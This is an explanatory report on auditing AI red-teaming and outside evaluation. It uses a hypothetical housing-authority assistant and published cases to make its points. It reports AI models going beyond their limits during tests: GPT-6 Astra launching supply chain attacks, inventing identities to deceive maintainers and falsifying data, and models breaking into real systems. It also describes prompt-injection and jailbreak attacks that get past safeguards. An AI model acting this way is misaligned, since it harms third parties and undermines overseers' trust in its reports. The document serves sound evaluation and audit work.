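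Next the auditor reruns some of the attacks on the current version. The results won't match the log exactly. If the log shows no successes in 50 tries for one letter and he gets three in 50, the log may still be accurate. With a true success rate of 3%, about a fifth of 50-try batches have no successes and about a fifth have three or more. If he gets 30 successes in 50, either the system has changed since the test or somebody recorded the results wrongly.

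Repeating a sample can show that the testers did what they claimed, but it can't reveal an attack that nobody tried. The auditor, or a specialist working for him, should also try new attacks, starting with the route that the log covers least. If the authority refuses to hand over the log without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion.

### A proposal for auditing the leading developers

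Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in January 2026 for the companies that develop the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor needs deeper access and more time, and has to take less on trust. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor still has to assume | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
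| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, test logs, internal documents and interviews | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to every model, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
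| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections as well | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests to confirm that staff ran them as described, much as the housing auditor would. AAL-3 was very difficult to reach when they wrote, and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

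Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business. They blame this incentive for the "rubber stamping" of company accounts before the 2008 financial crisis. Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That limit may be too strict for frontier AI, which has very few clients.

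At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Insurers could, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. A regulator could also distribute money from a fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a shared fund, paid for by the leading companies and started by the Frontier Model Forum. No company would pay its own assessor directly, but the companies might still influence the choice of assessors unless someone else controlled the fund.

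A company may also approach several auditors and hire the most lenient. For example, the housing authority might get quotes from three firms and choose the only one willing to leave out the stored case files. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard contract that sets a minimum for access, independence and reporting, so that a lenient firm has less to offer. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in a company they audit.

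These rules may be hard to apply because the profession is so small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI for safety. Many of the best-qualified have worked for a developer or own its shares. The proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor, which seems a sensible compromise as long as the report names those employees.

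Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would gain from more demand for audits, so readers have reason to check its cost estimates and recommended levels against other views. Readers still need to know what an auditor took on trust. The housing authority could never justify a $300,000 audit, but a hired firm could add one paragraph to its report saying what it took on trust.

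### Rules and promises on outside review

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The evaluators must have adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company is exempt if its model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because so few evaluators are available, companies might often be able to use the second exemption.

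Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. It was also unclear who would count as independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require, and was planning a workshop for July.

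In the United States, outside review of the leading developers depends largely on promises. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That wording doesn't specify most of the seven parts of independence. Depending on what "independent" means, a company might satisfy it by using a firm that it chose and paid, and whose report it could edit.

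Two of these companies had already gone further. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead of testing a finished model from outside. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so they could observe training and speak to staff, which would remove much of the disadvantage outside evaluators usually have.

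Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators is weaker on financial independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, and Accenture apparently would not meet that condition. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots that non-profits would fund themselves.

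CNBC reported in October that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside evaluators, whom it had not yet announced. OpenAI had also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an evaluator with permission to interview staff will learn little if the staff are afraid to talk. An auditor should check that the contract sets out what employees may tell evaluators and protects employees who talk to them.

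According to the European Commission (2025), the EU code's safety and security chapter and Article 55 of the AI Act apply only to model developers. The White House accord and the laboratories' pledges don't cover the authority's assistant either. If the authority wants an independent test, it has to write the terms into its own contract.

The security department or the authority's audit committee, instead of the head of software, could choose the firm and pay it a fixed fee on delivery, whatever the result. The firm could add targets to the plan and keep a copy of every prompt and response. The authority could attach a written reply correcting factual errors, but could not edit the report. The audit committee would receive the report on the same day as the head of software.

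## What independent tests have found that developers' tests had not

An independent test on these terms takes money and time, but published cases give the housing authority some reason to think that outsiders would find what its own testers had missed. Outside teams have found serious flaws in products already in use, and one government team ranked two models in the opposite order from their developer's ranking. But outsiders have also confirmed developers' results, found less than the developer did, and caused accidents. They also differed from the developers' teams in many ways besides independence, so it is hard to tell how much their independence mattered.

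### Two flaws in a released agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave the testers early access to learn how the product was built, and they later attacked the released version.

The testers found two new conventional security vulnerabilities and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the two with a prompt injection that took control of the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where she had logged in.

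OpenAI had tested the product internally and still calls the vulnerabilities "novel", which is good evidence that its own testers had missed them. OpenAI credits the discovery to the team's mix of skills in ordinary cybersecurity and attacks on AI agents, so its own testers did not necessarily miss the vulnerabilities because they worked for OpenAI. In the housing case, a penetration tester might find a harmless-looking fault in the program that opens payslips, and a prompt injection specialist might get the assistant to open a file but gain nothing from it. Somebody has to combine the two findings, and the authority could hire a person who can do that onto its own staff.

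### The covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO dated its report 16 October and published it on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive device and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators then tried to obtain information that would help someone carry out the attack, which tested the platforms' resistance to jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

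All four platforms resisted at first, but the investigators got past each platform's safeguards in under 12 hours. They built plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and expert advice. GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable. It withheld the prompts and methods and did not reveal which platform produced which result. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* adds that some of the answers contained mistakes and that the investigators did not test every instruction.

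Random assignment meant that GAO could not pick the scenario each platform would handle worst. But GAO ran only one test per platform, and it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. If all four platforms had the same chance of failing, four failures out of four would be consistent with a chance as low as 47% (0.47^4 is about 0.05), though their chances probably differed. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covers another outside test, from late 2025, in which chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses on average. Perplexity helped in every response, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. GAO's design could not measure differences of that size between products.

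GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, and the two interpreted the results differently. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the company's representatives pointed out that about a third of the prompts had produced harmless answers and another third refusals, while others had led the model to suggest something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators got what they were after. GAO's way of counting is better for adversarial testing because an attacker needs only a few useful answers and can ignore the rest. The company's count is still useful to engineers who have to find out which prompts produced harmful answers.

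The companies' stronger objection concerned how much the chatbots had contributed. Anthropic said that GAO had no baseline for what the same investigators could have found without a chatbot. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from what the investigators had added. Without that separation, the test shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much the failure would help an attacker.

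All four companies also said that their products had improved. GAO had tested that spring's consumer models, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported more refusals and safer alternatives in general, and said that Astra refused the requests behind three earlier responses that had fallen short of OpenAI's policies. If those three were among the 325, OpenAI found fault with fewer than 1% of them, although GAO considered the test a clear failure.

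Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the replay. Even if every figure is right, the replay used a fixed list of prompts, each of which the investigators had written in response to what the older model had just said. If Astra had refused, they would have tried something else, and the replay can't show whether that would have worked. A new test of up to 12 hours on Astra, with investigators free to change their approach, would be much fairer. Anthropic made a more modest request in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, asking for enough detail to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

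GAO probably did not discover a weakness that was new to the developers. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can be defeated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had already reported in December 2025 that every system it tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI also found that safeguards were improving, since the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours.

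The covert test added evidence of how the companies dealt with a customer they took to be real. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

### Opposite rankings of the same two models

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack computer systems outside its assignment. OpenAI also tested for this behaviour.

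OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which used the hardest problems from a set of hacking challenges. In these challenges, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it has broken in. OpenAI planted a second flag in a nearby part of the test system that the model should not attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

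AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that had nothing to do with its task. It wrote malicious code for them, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made some honest contributions to win trust. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

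AISI published fuller results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A supply chain attack corrupts software that other people will install, as in the Cline case. The 29.2% and the earlier 12% were published separately and may reflect different scenarios or ways of counting, so they should not be combined.

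Astra was much better than Sol at leaving other systems alone on OpenAI's test, but much worse on AISI's. Both results can be correct. OpenAI's test covered two planted services inside a test system, while AISI's covered a whole simulated internet with people to deceive. Astra is also more capable, so Sol may have attempted some attacks that it lacked the ability to complete. Astra looked more careful in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

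The main doubt about AISI's result is whether Astra knew its environment was simulated. Its written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly pointed out the simulation's mistakes. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves on the real internet. AISI was still testing this when OpenAI published the card. The card also notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going out of scope, so a model's statement that a target is fake is not very reassuring.

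OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's findings in its system card on the day of release, but the card's account of AISI's supply chain test gives no figure for Sol, so it did not show readers that the newer model had done worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published the same day, says that Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries" and does not mention AISI's test. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for the same omission. The announcement said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

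An auditor who relied on the launch announcement would therefore have recorded the developer's 0% and missed the outside result. The housing authority could make the same mistake if its managers read only the first page of a supplier's safety report.

### Where outsiders agreed or found less

Other outside tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra improved on Sol. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 prompt injection attacks selected from its public attack competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. In OpenAI's own automated test of indirect injection, the average success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

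The two tests count successes differently, but their figures can be roughly converted. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's rates would imply at least one success in 15 attempts about 44% of the time for Sol and 3% for Astra. Both tests show a large improvement, though it is smaller in Gray Swan's. This may be because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red's attacks in its test. A model may get better at resisting the attacker it trained against than at resisting others. This is only a suspicion, because the attacks and scenarios also differed and independence is doubtful.

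Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100. This also agrees with OpenAI's findings. However, in about half of the samples at maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

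AISI produced the most damaging result about Astra, but its tests do not always find problems. In a separate test, it found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports a similar result for four earlier models, although some of them often refused to help with the research.

In at least one case, the developer found more than the outside testers. Irregular, a security laboratory that tests models for OpenAI, measured how well Astra could attack other systems. Gooding reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges but never succeeded against a fully hardened target (one with all its defences in place). OpenAI's staff reported that Astra had broken into the official release of a web browser and gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system. They had given it source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself. Its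 first success against the browser took 29 hours, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12. The two assessments used different targets, but Irregular's result alone would have led to a lower estimate of what Astra could do.

### Outside tests that went wrong

An outside test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. In August, OpenAI described a similar accident at Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same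 name as the fictional company in the exercise.

AISI also had an incident that summer, in which the models it was testing created fake identities on GitHub, deceived software maintainers there and sent misleading e-mails. Axios counts 17 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers linked all of them to a few connected behaviours. Internet access was a deliberate part of the test, according to AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the models then attacked real targets.

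Developers have the same trouble with their own tests. In July, agents from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence therefore shows that hiring an outside tester does not remove the risk, but not that outsiders are more careless than developers.

Set-up errors can distort a result without hurting anyone. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company network with strong defences in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI published the error with the result, so readers can allow for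 it. In September, OpenAI also revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test.

The e-mail tool is the dangerous part of a test for the housing authority. A hired firm might attack a copy of the assistant that contains only invented tenants, but if the copy can still send real e-mail, a successful attack will send a message to an address the tester made up, which may belong to somebody. The contract should require the firm to block outgoing mail and internet access, check both blocks before the first attack, and report at once if anything gets out.

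Using simulated tools makes a test safer but less realistic. AISI's incident took place on the real internet, so there was no doubt that the models would deceive real people. Its later test of Astra used simulated tools and hurt nobody, but AISI had to consider whether Astra had noticed the simulation. The incident and the test are connected because AISI based the test on cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

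### Why these cases can't isolate independence

The outside teams differed from the developers in many ways besides their employer. The table shows the goals and resources of five of these teams.

| Tester | Goal | Access | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Take over the agent's computer session | Early access, then the released product | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 |
| GAO | Obtain information usable in an attack | Consumer platforms with safeguards on | Consumer models of spring 2026 |
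| AISI | See whether the model attacks targets outside its task | Filters against hacking switched off | Astra before release |
| Gray Swan | Redirect the model with planted instructions | A version with safeguards on | Astra, for its release |
| Apollo Research | Find deception and sabotage | Visible reasoning for two of three days | Near-final Astra |

Any of these differences could explain why a team found something new. In AISI's own experiment, a more explicit statement about internet access cut Astra's rate of out-of-scope attacks from 12% to 0.4%, with the same testers and model. Two equally honest teams could therefore publish very different rates because one wrote clearer instructions.

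The order of testing also favours outsiders. A developer normally tests first and fixes much of what it finds, so the outside team can find only flaws the developer missed or decided to leave. Suppose the housing authority's software team finds and fixes 30 flaws before a hired firm finds two more. The public would hear that independent testers found two flaws the developer had overlooked, but probably not that the developer had already fixed 30.

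Selective publication may add to this effect. A government institute has more reason to write about an unexpected attack than about a model that did nothing unusual, though AISI has published both kinds of result. Developers that control publication may hold back the worst findings, which would have the opposite effect. The published cases cannot show which effect is larger.

### A comparison that would isolate it

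In a fair comparison, the developer's team and the independent team would test the same version of a system, which nobody would change until both had finished. Both teams would have the same documents, permissions, working days, computing budget, goals and criteria for success. Graders would score the logs without knowing which team had produced them.

This would still mix independence with knowledge of the system, because its developers remember details that no document contains. A better test would recruit outside testers and assign them at random. Half would report to the head of software, who wants to launch soon and decides who gets the next contract. The rest would report to the audit committee, for a fixed fee and with a guarantee that nobody could edit their report. Any consistent difference between the two groups would come from the terms on which they worked.

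The experiment also needs a second in-house team, because a second round of testing usually finds more flaws, whoever does it. In a hypothetical example, the authority's software team has found 12 flaws but not yet fixed them, and two other teams then test the same version without seeing its list.

| Second team | Flaws found | Already on the software team's list | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another in-house team | 10 | 7 | 3 |
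| Independent team | 10 | 5 | 5 |

An observer who ignored the first row would credit independence with finding five new flaws. The first row shows that independence could explain at most two of them, and even those might be due to chance. The experimenters would have to repeat the comparison on many systems, because one unusually skilled tester can affect the results more than the terms on which testers are hired.

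They should also compare each team's final report with its log, because independence may affect what testers report more than what they find. A team under pressure to launch could find all ten flaws and report six, and someone comparing only the published reports would wrongly conclude that it had missed the other four.

None of the tests described above comes close to this design. The nearest is the pair of injection tests by OpenAI and Gray Swan, which covered the same two models but used different attacks and counted results differently. OpenAI's replay of GAO's requests used the same prompts, but with a different tester and a different model. AISI compared three models under the same conditions, which is a sound way to study models, but only one team did the testing.

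The housing authority can't afford the full experiment, but it could use an ordinary outside test to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, if it withholds its own list of flaws until the hired firm has finished. If the software team found 12 flaws, the firm found ten, and five were the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 5, or 24. Together the two teams found 17 different flaws, so about seven would remain. The method assumes that the teams worked separately and that every flaw was equally easy to find. Easy flaws tend to turn up on both lists, so the true number remaining is probably higher.

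## How the three findings are written, graded and closed

An auditor can report a finding about the housing authority's testing without identifying a flaw in the assistant. He needs a rule that required a test, and evidence that the authority skipped the test or did it badly. Suppose the authority's release policy contains these three rules.

- **Rule 6:** The project team must test every public system against deliberate misuse before launch.
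- **Rule 7:** If a system reads text from outsiders and can open tenants' records or send messages, testers must try to take control of it through every route that such text can take.
- **Rule 8:** Somebody outside the build team should test any system that rule 7 covers.

The authority launched the assistant in three versions, and its internal auditor reported one finding on each.

### The findings in full

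Version 1 answered questions and read uploaded documents, but could not open case files or send anything. The team had tested only whether it worked.

- **Criterion:** Rule 6.
- **Condition:** All 412 cases in the test file use questions and documents that the team expected from tenants. The security department confirmed in writing that it had no other tests of the assistant.
- **Cause:** The team wrote its tests from the service requirements, none of which mentions misuse.
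- **Effect:** A forged letter could make the assistant give a tenant false advice, and the authority doesn't know how easily.
- **Recommendation:** The head of software should add misuse to the requirements and test version 1 against it by 30 April.

Version 2 could also open the logged-in tenant's case file and send e-mail. The team had attacked it, but not with prompt injection.

- **Criterion:** Rule 7.
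- **Condition:** The log contains 340 attacks, all typed into the chat window to provoke abusive or illegal answers. None tried to make the assistant open a file or send an e-mail, and none arrived in an uploaded document, a file name or a stored letter.
- **Cause:** The software team's plan left hostile documents to the security department, whose own plan covered only the servers and the login page.
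- **Effect:** A stranger's letter could make the assistant e-mail a tenant's case file, including her bank details, to an outside address. The approval screen might not stop it, because it releases unapproved messages after ten minutes.
- **Recommendation:** The head of software should immediately switch off e-mail in any conversation that includes outside text. The head of security should test every route by 30 June.

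Version 3 ran on a newer model. The software team tested every route, but nobody else did.

- **Criterion:** Rule 8, which is a recommendation.
- **Condition:** The four programmers who built version 3 chose, carried out and graded all 900 attacks.
- **Cause:** The head of software found an outside firm too expensive and did not ask the security department.
- **Effect:** The team reported two successes, a rate of 0.2%. The authority can't tell how much of that low rate is due to the assistant and how much to the team's choices.
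- **Recommendation:** The head of security should regrade a sample, repeat some attacks, try new ones and report to the audit committee by 30 September.

### A weak version of the same finding

The auditor's first draft on version 2 read: "No red teaming was performed." The head of software could have disputed this by producing the log of 340 attacks. The draft also cited no rule, so the authority could have replied that nobody had required red teaming. It left out what could go wrong, so the authority might have responded by repeating the same kind of test, an afternoon of trying to make the assistant swear.

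The final version names the untested routes, the data within reach and the rule that the authority broke. The authority can still dispute it, for example by finding a log of tests with hostile payslips in another department, but both sides know what evidence would settle it. The US Department of Agriculture's inspectors wrote a similar finding on missing authorizations, which named the requirement and gave a count of 73 systems out of 82.

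If the auditor has also made an attack work, the finding should explain how to repeat it and how often it succeeded, as OWASP recommends.

A certification auditor must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with detailed evidence, but must not suggest its cause or solution. The client analyses the cause and proposes the remedy. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces these international rules. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems, treats recommending specific solutions as a conflict of interest. An auditor who had recommended a particular filter, for example, would later have to judge their own advice.

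The authority's release policy would still be a valid criterion in a certification audit, because the auditor has to confirm that the client follows its own policies and procedures.

### Major, minor or observation

The internal auditor can use the same grades as certification auditors. European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. A nonconformity may be major if it raises significant doubt that a process is under effective control or that a product will meet its requirements. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can also count as a major one together, so the auditor should check whether the authority launched other systems without misuse tests.

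The rules don't define "observation", but many auditors use the word. One certification body wanted to use it for a finding that could lead to a nonconformity later. European Accreditation's *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020) allows this if auditors can clearly distinguish observations from opportunities for improvement and the certification scheme doesn't prohibit it. Auditors must still decide whether the client has failed to meet a requirement before they grade the finding, and they may not record a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement.

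A missing test is therefore a nonconformity or an observation depending on the wording of the rule. If it is a nonconformity, it is graded major or minor based partly on the possible harm.

| Version | Rule | Text from outsiders | Private data within reach | Power to act | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must | Uploaded documents | Only what the tenant uploads | None | Minor nonconformity |
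| 2 | Must | Uploaded documents, file names, stored letters | The tenant's case file | E-mail to any address | Major nonconformity |
| 3 | Should | Uploaded documents, file names, stored letters | The tenant's case file | E-mail to any address | Observation |

In version 1, a hostile letter could mislead the tenant who uploaded it, but its author could not steal anything. In version 2, the author could get the tenant's bank details by e-mail. This raises significant doubt that the authority can keep case files private, which is surely one of its management system's intended results.

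The auditor should also consider whether the harm lasts or spreads. OWASP ranks flaws in AI agents partly by whether they persist between sessions, whether they can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo the damage. The authority can correct a false rent figure but can't recall a case file emailed to a stranger. A hostile letter in a stored case file may take effect each time the assistant opens the file.

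An attack's low success rate is a poor reason to lower the finding's grade when the harm is severe. A fast response to the attack can be a better reason, because OWASP lets testers consider whether an alert would limit the damage. An alert that reaches an officer an hour after the e-mail was sent would not help much.

If rule 7 had said "should", the auditor could have reported only an observation on version 2. He could also have looked for a firmer criterion, and he could have warned managers at once, as certification auditors must when the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk.

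The minor grade can be too lenient for a missing test. The question to European Accreditation concerned a certification body that had found a minor gap in a company's management review. The company changed its template, and the body issued the certificate before anyone had used the new one. The questioner objected that the body had knowingly certified a company that did not meet every requirement. European Accreditation answered in March 2018 that the rules allow this, because an auditor can close a minor nonconformity based on an accepted plan and check the result at the next audit.

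That is reasonable for a template, because everyone knows what was missing from it. A plan to test version 1 is different because the test's results are still unknown. The auditor should grade a missing test as minor only if the authority could tolerate the worst result the test might plausibly produce.

### When a missing test is not a finding

The leaflet tool described earlier is low-risk enough to need no attack test, because it reads no text from outsiders, has no private data and cannot take actions. Meeting only some of these conditions might not be enough to justify skipping the test. For example, a chatbot with no private data and no tools can still give tenants false advice if it reads web pages that strangers can edit.

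Rule 6 would not apply to the leaflet tool, because the public can't use it. But if the rule covered every system, skipping the test would be a nonconformity even for this tool. The auditor can't waive a "must" just because he thinks the risk is small. To skip the test, the authority would have to use an exception in its policy or change it.

An organisation can also accept a risk instead of testing for it, if its rules allow it. Suppose the head of software writes "prompt injection: accepted" in the project file for version 2. This should not satisfy the auditor, because the head of software wants the launch and has no authority over tenants' data. A proper acceptance would contain the following.

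- The attack, the data it could reach and the people it could harm
- A plain statement that nobody has tested for it
- The temporary limits in place, such as no e-mail after an upload
- The signature of someone with authority over that risk, dated before the launch
- A date on which the acceptance expires

The signatory needs to know that no test took place. A chief executive who accepts a measured attack success rate of 1% knows roughly how much risk she is accepting, but without a test she could be accepting a rate of 60%. She also can't waive a legal duty or an obligation under a contract with someone else.

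Some risks are too large for managers to accept on their own. According to the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, global standards require internal auditors to agree with the board on how to document and communicate any accepted risk that exceeds the organisation's risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to take). The authority should also list the attacks whose risk it has accepted. OWASP advises testers to set such attacks aside for later, because an organisation's circumstances and risk appetite can change.

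### Common replies from management

The head of software might answer the finding on version 2 in several ways, each of them good in some circumstances.

The authority may reply, "Our supplier is certified." The certificate covers the company that supplies the model, but rule 7 concerns an application that the company has never seen. The reply would be much stronger if the authority had bought the whole assistant from one supplier and could produce that supplier's attack log for the version in use.

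The statement "We have a filter" shows that a control exists, but not that it works. A log of attacks, and reworded versions of each, sent through the filter with its live settings would be evidence of whether it does. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to check that the organisation updates its filters as attacks change and reviews how well they work.

Managers may say "Only staff use it" about tools other than the public assistant. That would be a good answer for the leaflet tool, but not for one like Cline's, which strangers could write to.

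The head of software may be partly right that the next model will fix the problem, since newer models resist injection better in many published tests. But tenants are using the current model, and the authority will have no evidence of how the next one behaves in this application until somebody tests it. The auditor could agree to wait if the authority switches off e-mail in the meantime and sets a date for the test.

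If a reply contains new evidence, the auditor should correct or withdraw the finding. If the two sides still disagree, certification rules require the auditor to record the disagreement. An internal auditor could do the same, so that the audit committee sees both arguments.

### What closes each finding

The authority has to fix the problem and remove its cause. For version 2, it would run the missing test and deal with whatever the test reveals, which auditors call a correction. It would also make one person responsible for testing the system with hostile documents before every release, which is a corrective action. If it made only the correction, version 4 could go live with the same gap.

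The grade affects how much evidence the auditor needs. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, a certification body must verify the remedy for a major nonconformity before it grants a certificate. If it can't within six months of the last day of the Stage 2 audit, it must repeat Stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to review and accept the client's plan.

| Finding | Evidence that closes it | Evidence that does not |
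|---|---|---|
| Functional testing only | A threat model, and records of attacks based on it, with results and fixes | A new policy that requires attack tests |
| No prompt injection test | Prompts, responses and actions for every route, and a repeated test after the fixes | An invoice for a scanner, or its report on the code |
| Red teaming only by the build team | An outside test, or an internal one that somebody independent has checked | A second round of attacks by the build team |

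A new policy is only the design of a control, and the auditor has to see the control work at least once, which the log from the next release could show. The policy may still be a useful part of the corrective action, but version 1 broke an existing rule, so another rule would probably not remove the cause.

A scanner that only reads code can't close the finding. One that sends attacks might help if the team sets it up to upload real files, adds attacks aimed at case files and keeps the full log. The log is then the evidence, and the auditor would judge it like any other test record.

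The Cloud Security Alliance suggests checking that every finding has a remediation plan with dates, a status, a named owner and evidence of completion. It also tells auditors to confirm that somebody verified the fix after it went live. A fix that worked on the test copy can fail on the live system, for instance because a programmer forgot to copy a setting.

If the missing test reveals a flaw, the auditor should report the flaw as a separate finding. Otherwise the authority could run the test, discover that a prompt injection in a letter can extract case files, and close the only open finding because the test was done.

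The number of repeat runs after a fix should depend on how often the attack worked before. Suppose a hostile letter succeeded in 3 of 50 runs, or 6%. If the fix does nothing and the team repeats the letter 20 times, the chance that the attack fails every time is 0.94^20, or about 29%. With 50 repeats, the chance falls to about 5%. By the rule of three, an attack with a low success rate q needs about 3/q repeats to bring that chance down to about 5%.

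The true rate could have been lower than 6%, so more repeats would be safer. The testers should also try reworded versions of the letter.

### Changing what the assistant can do

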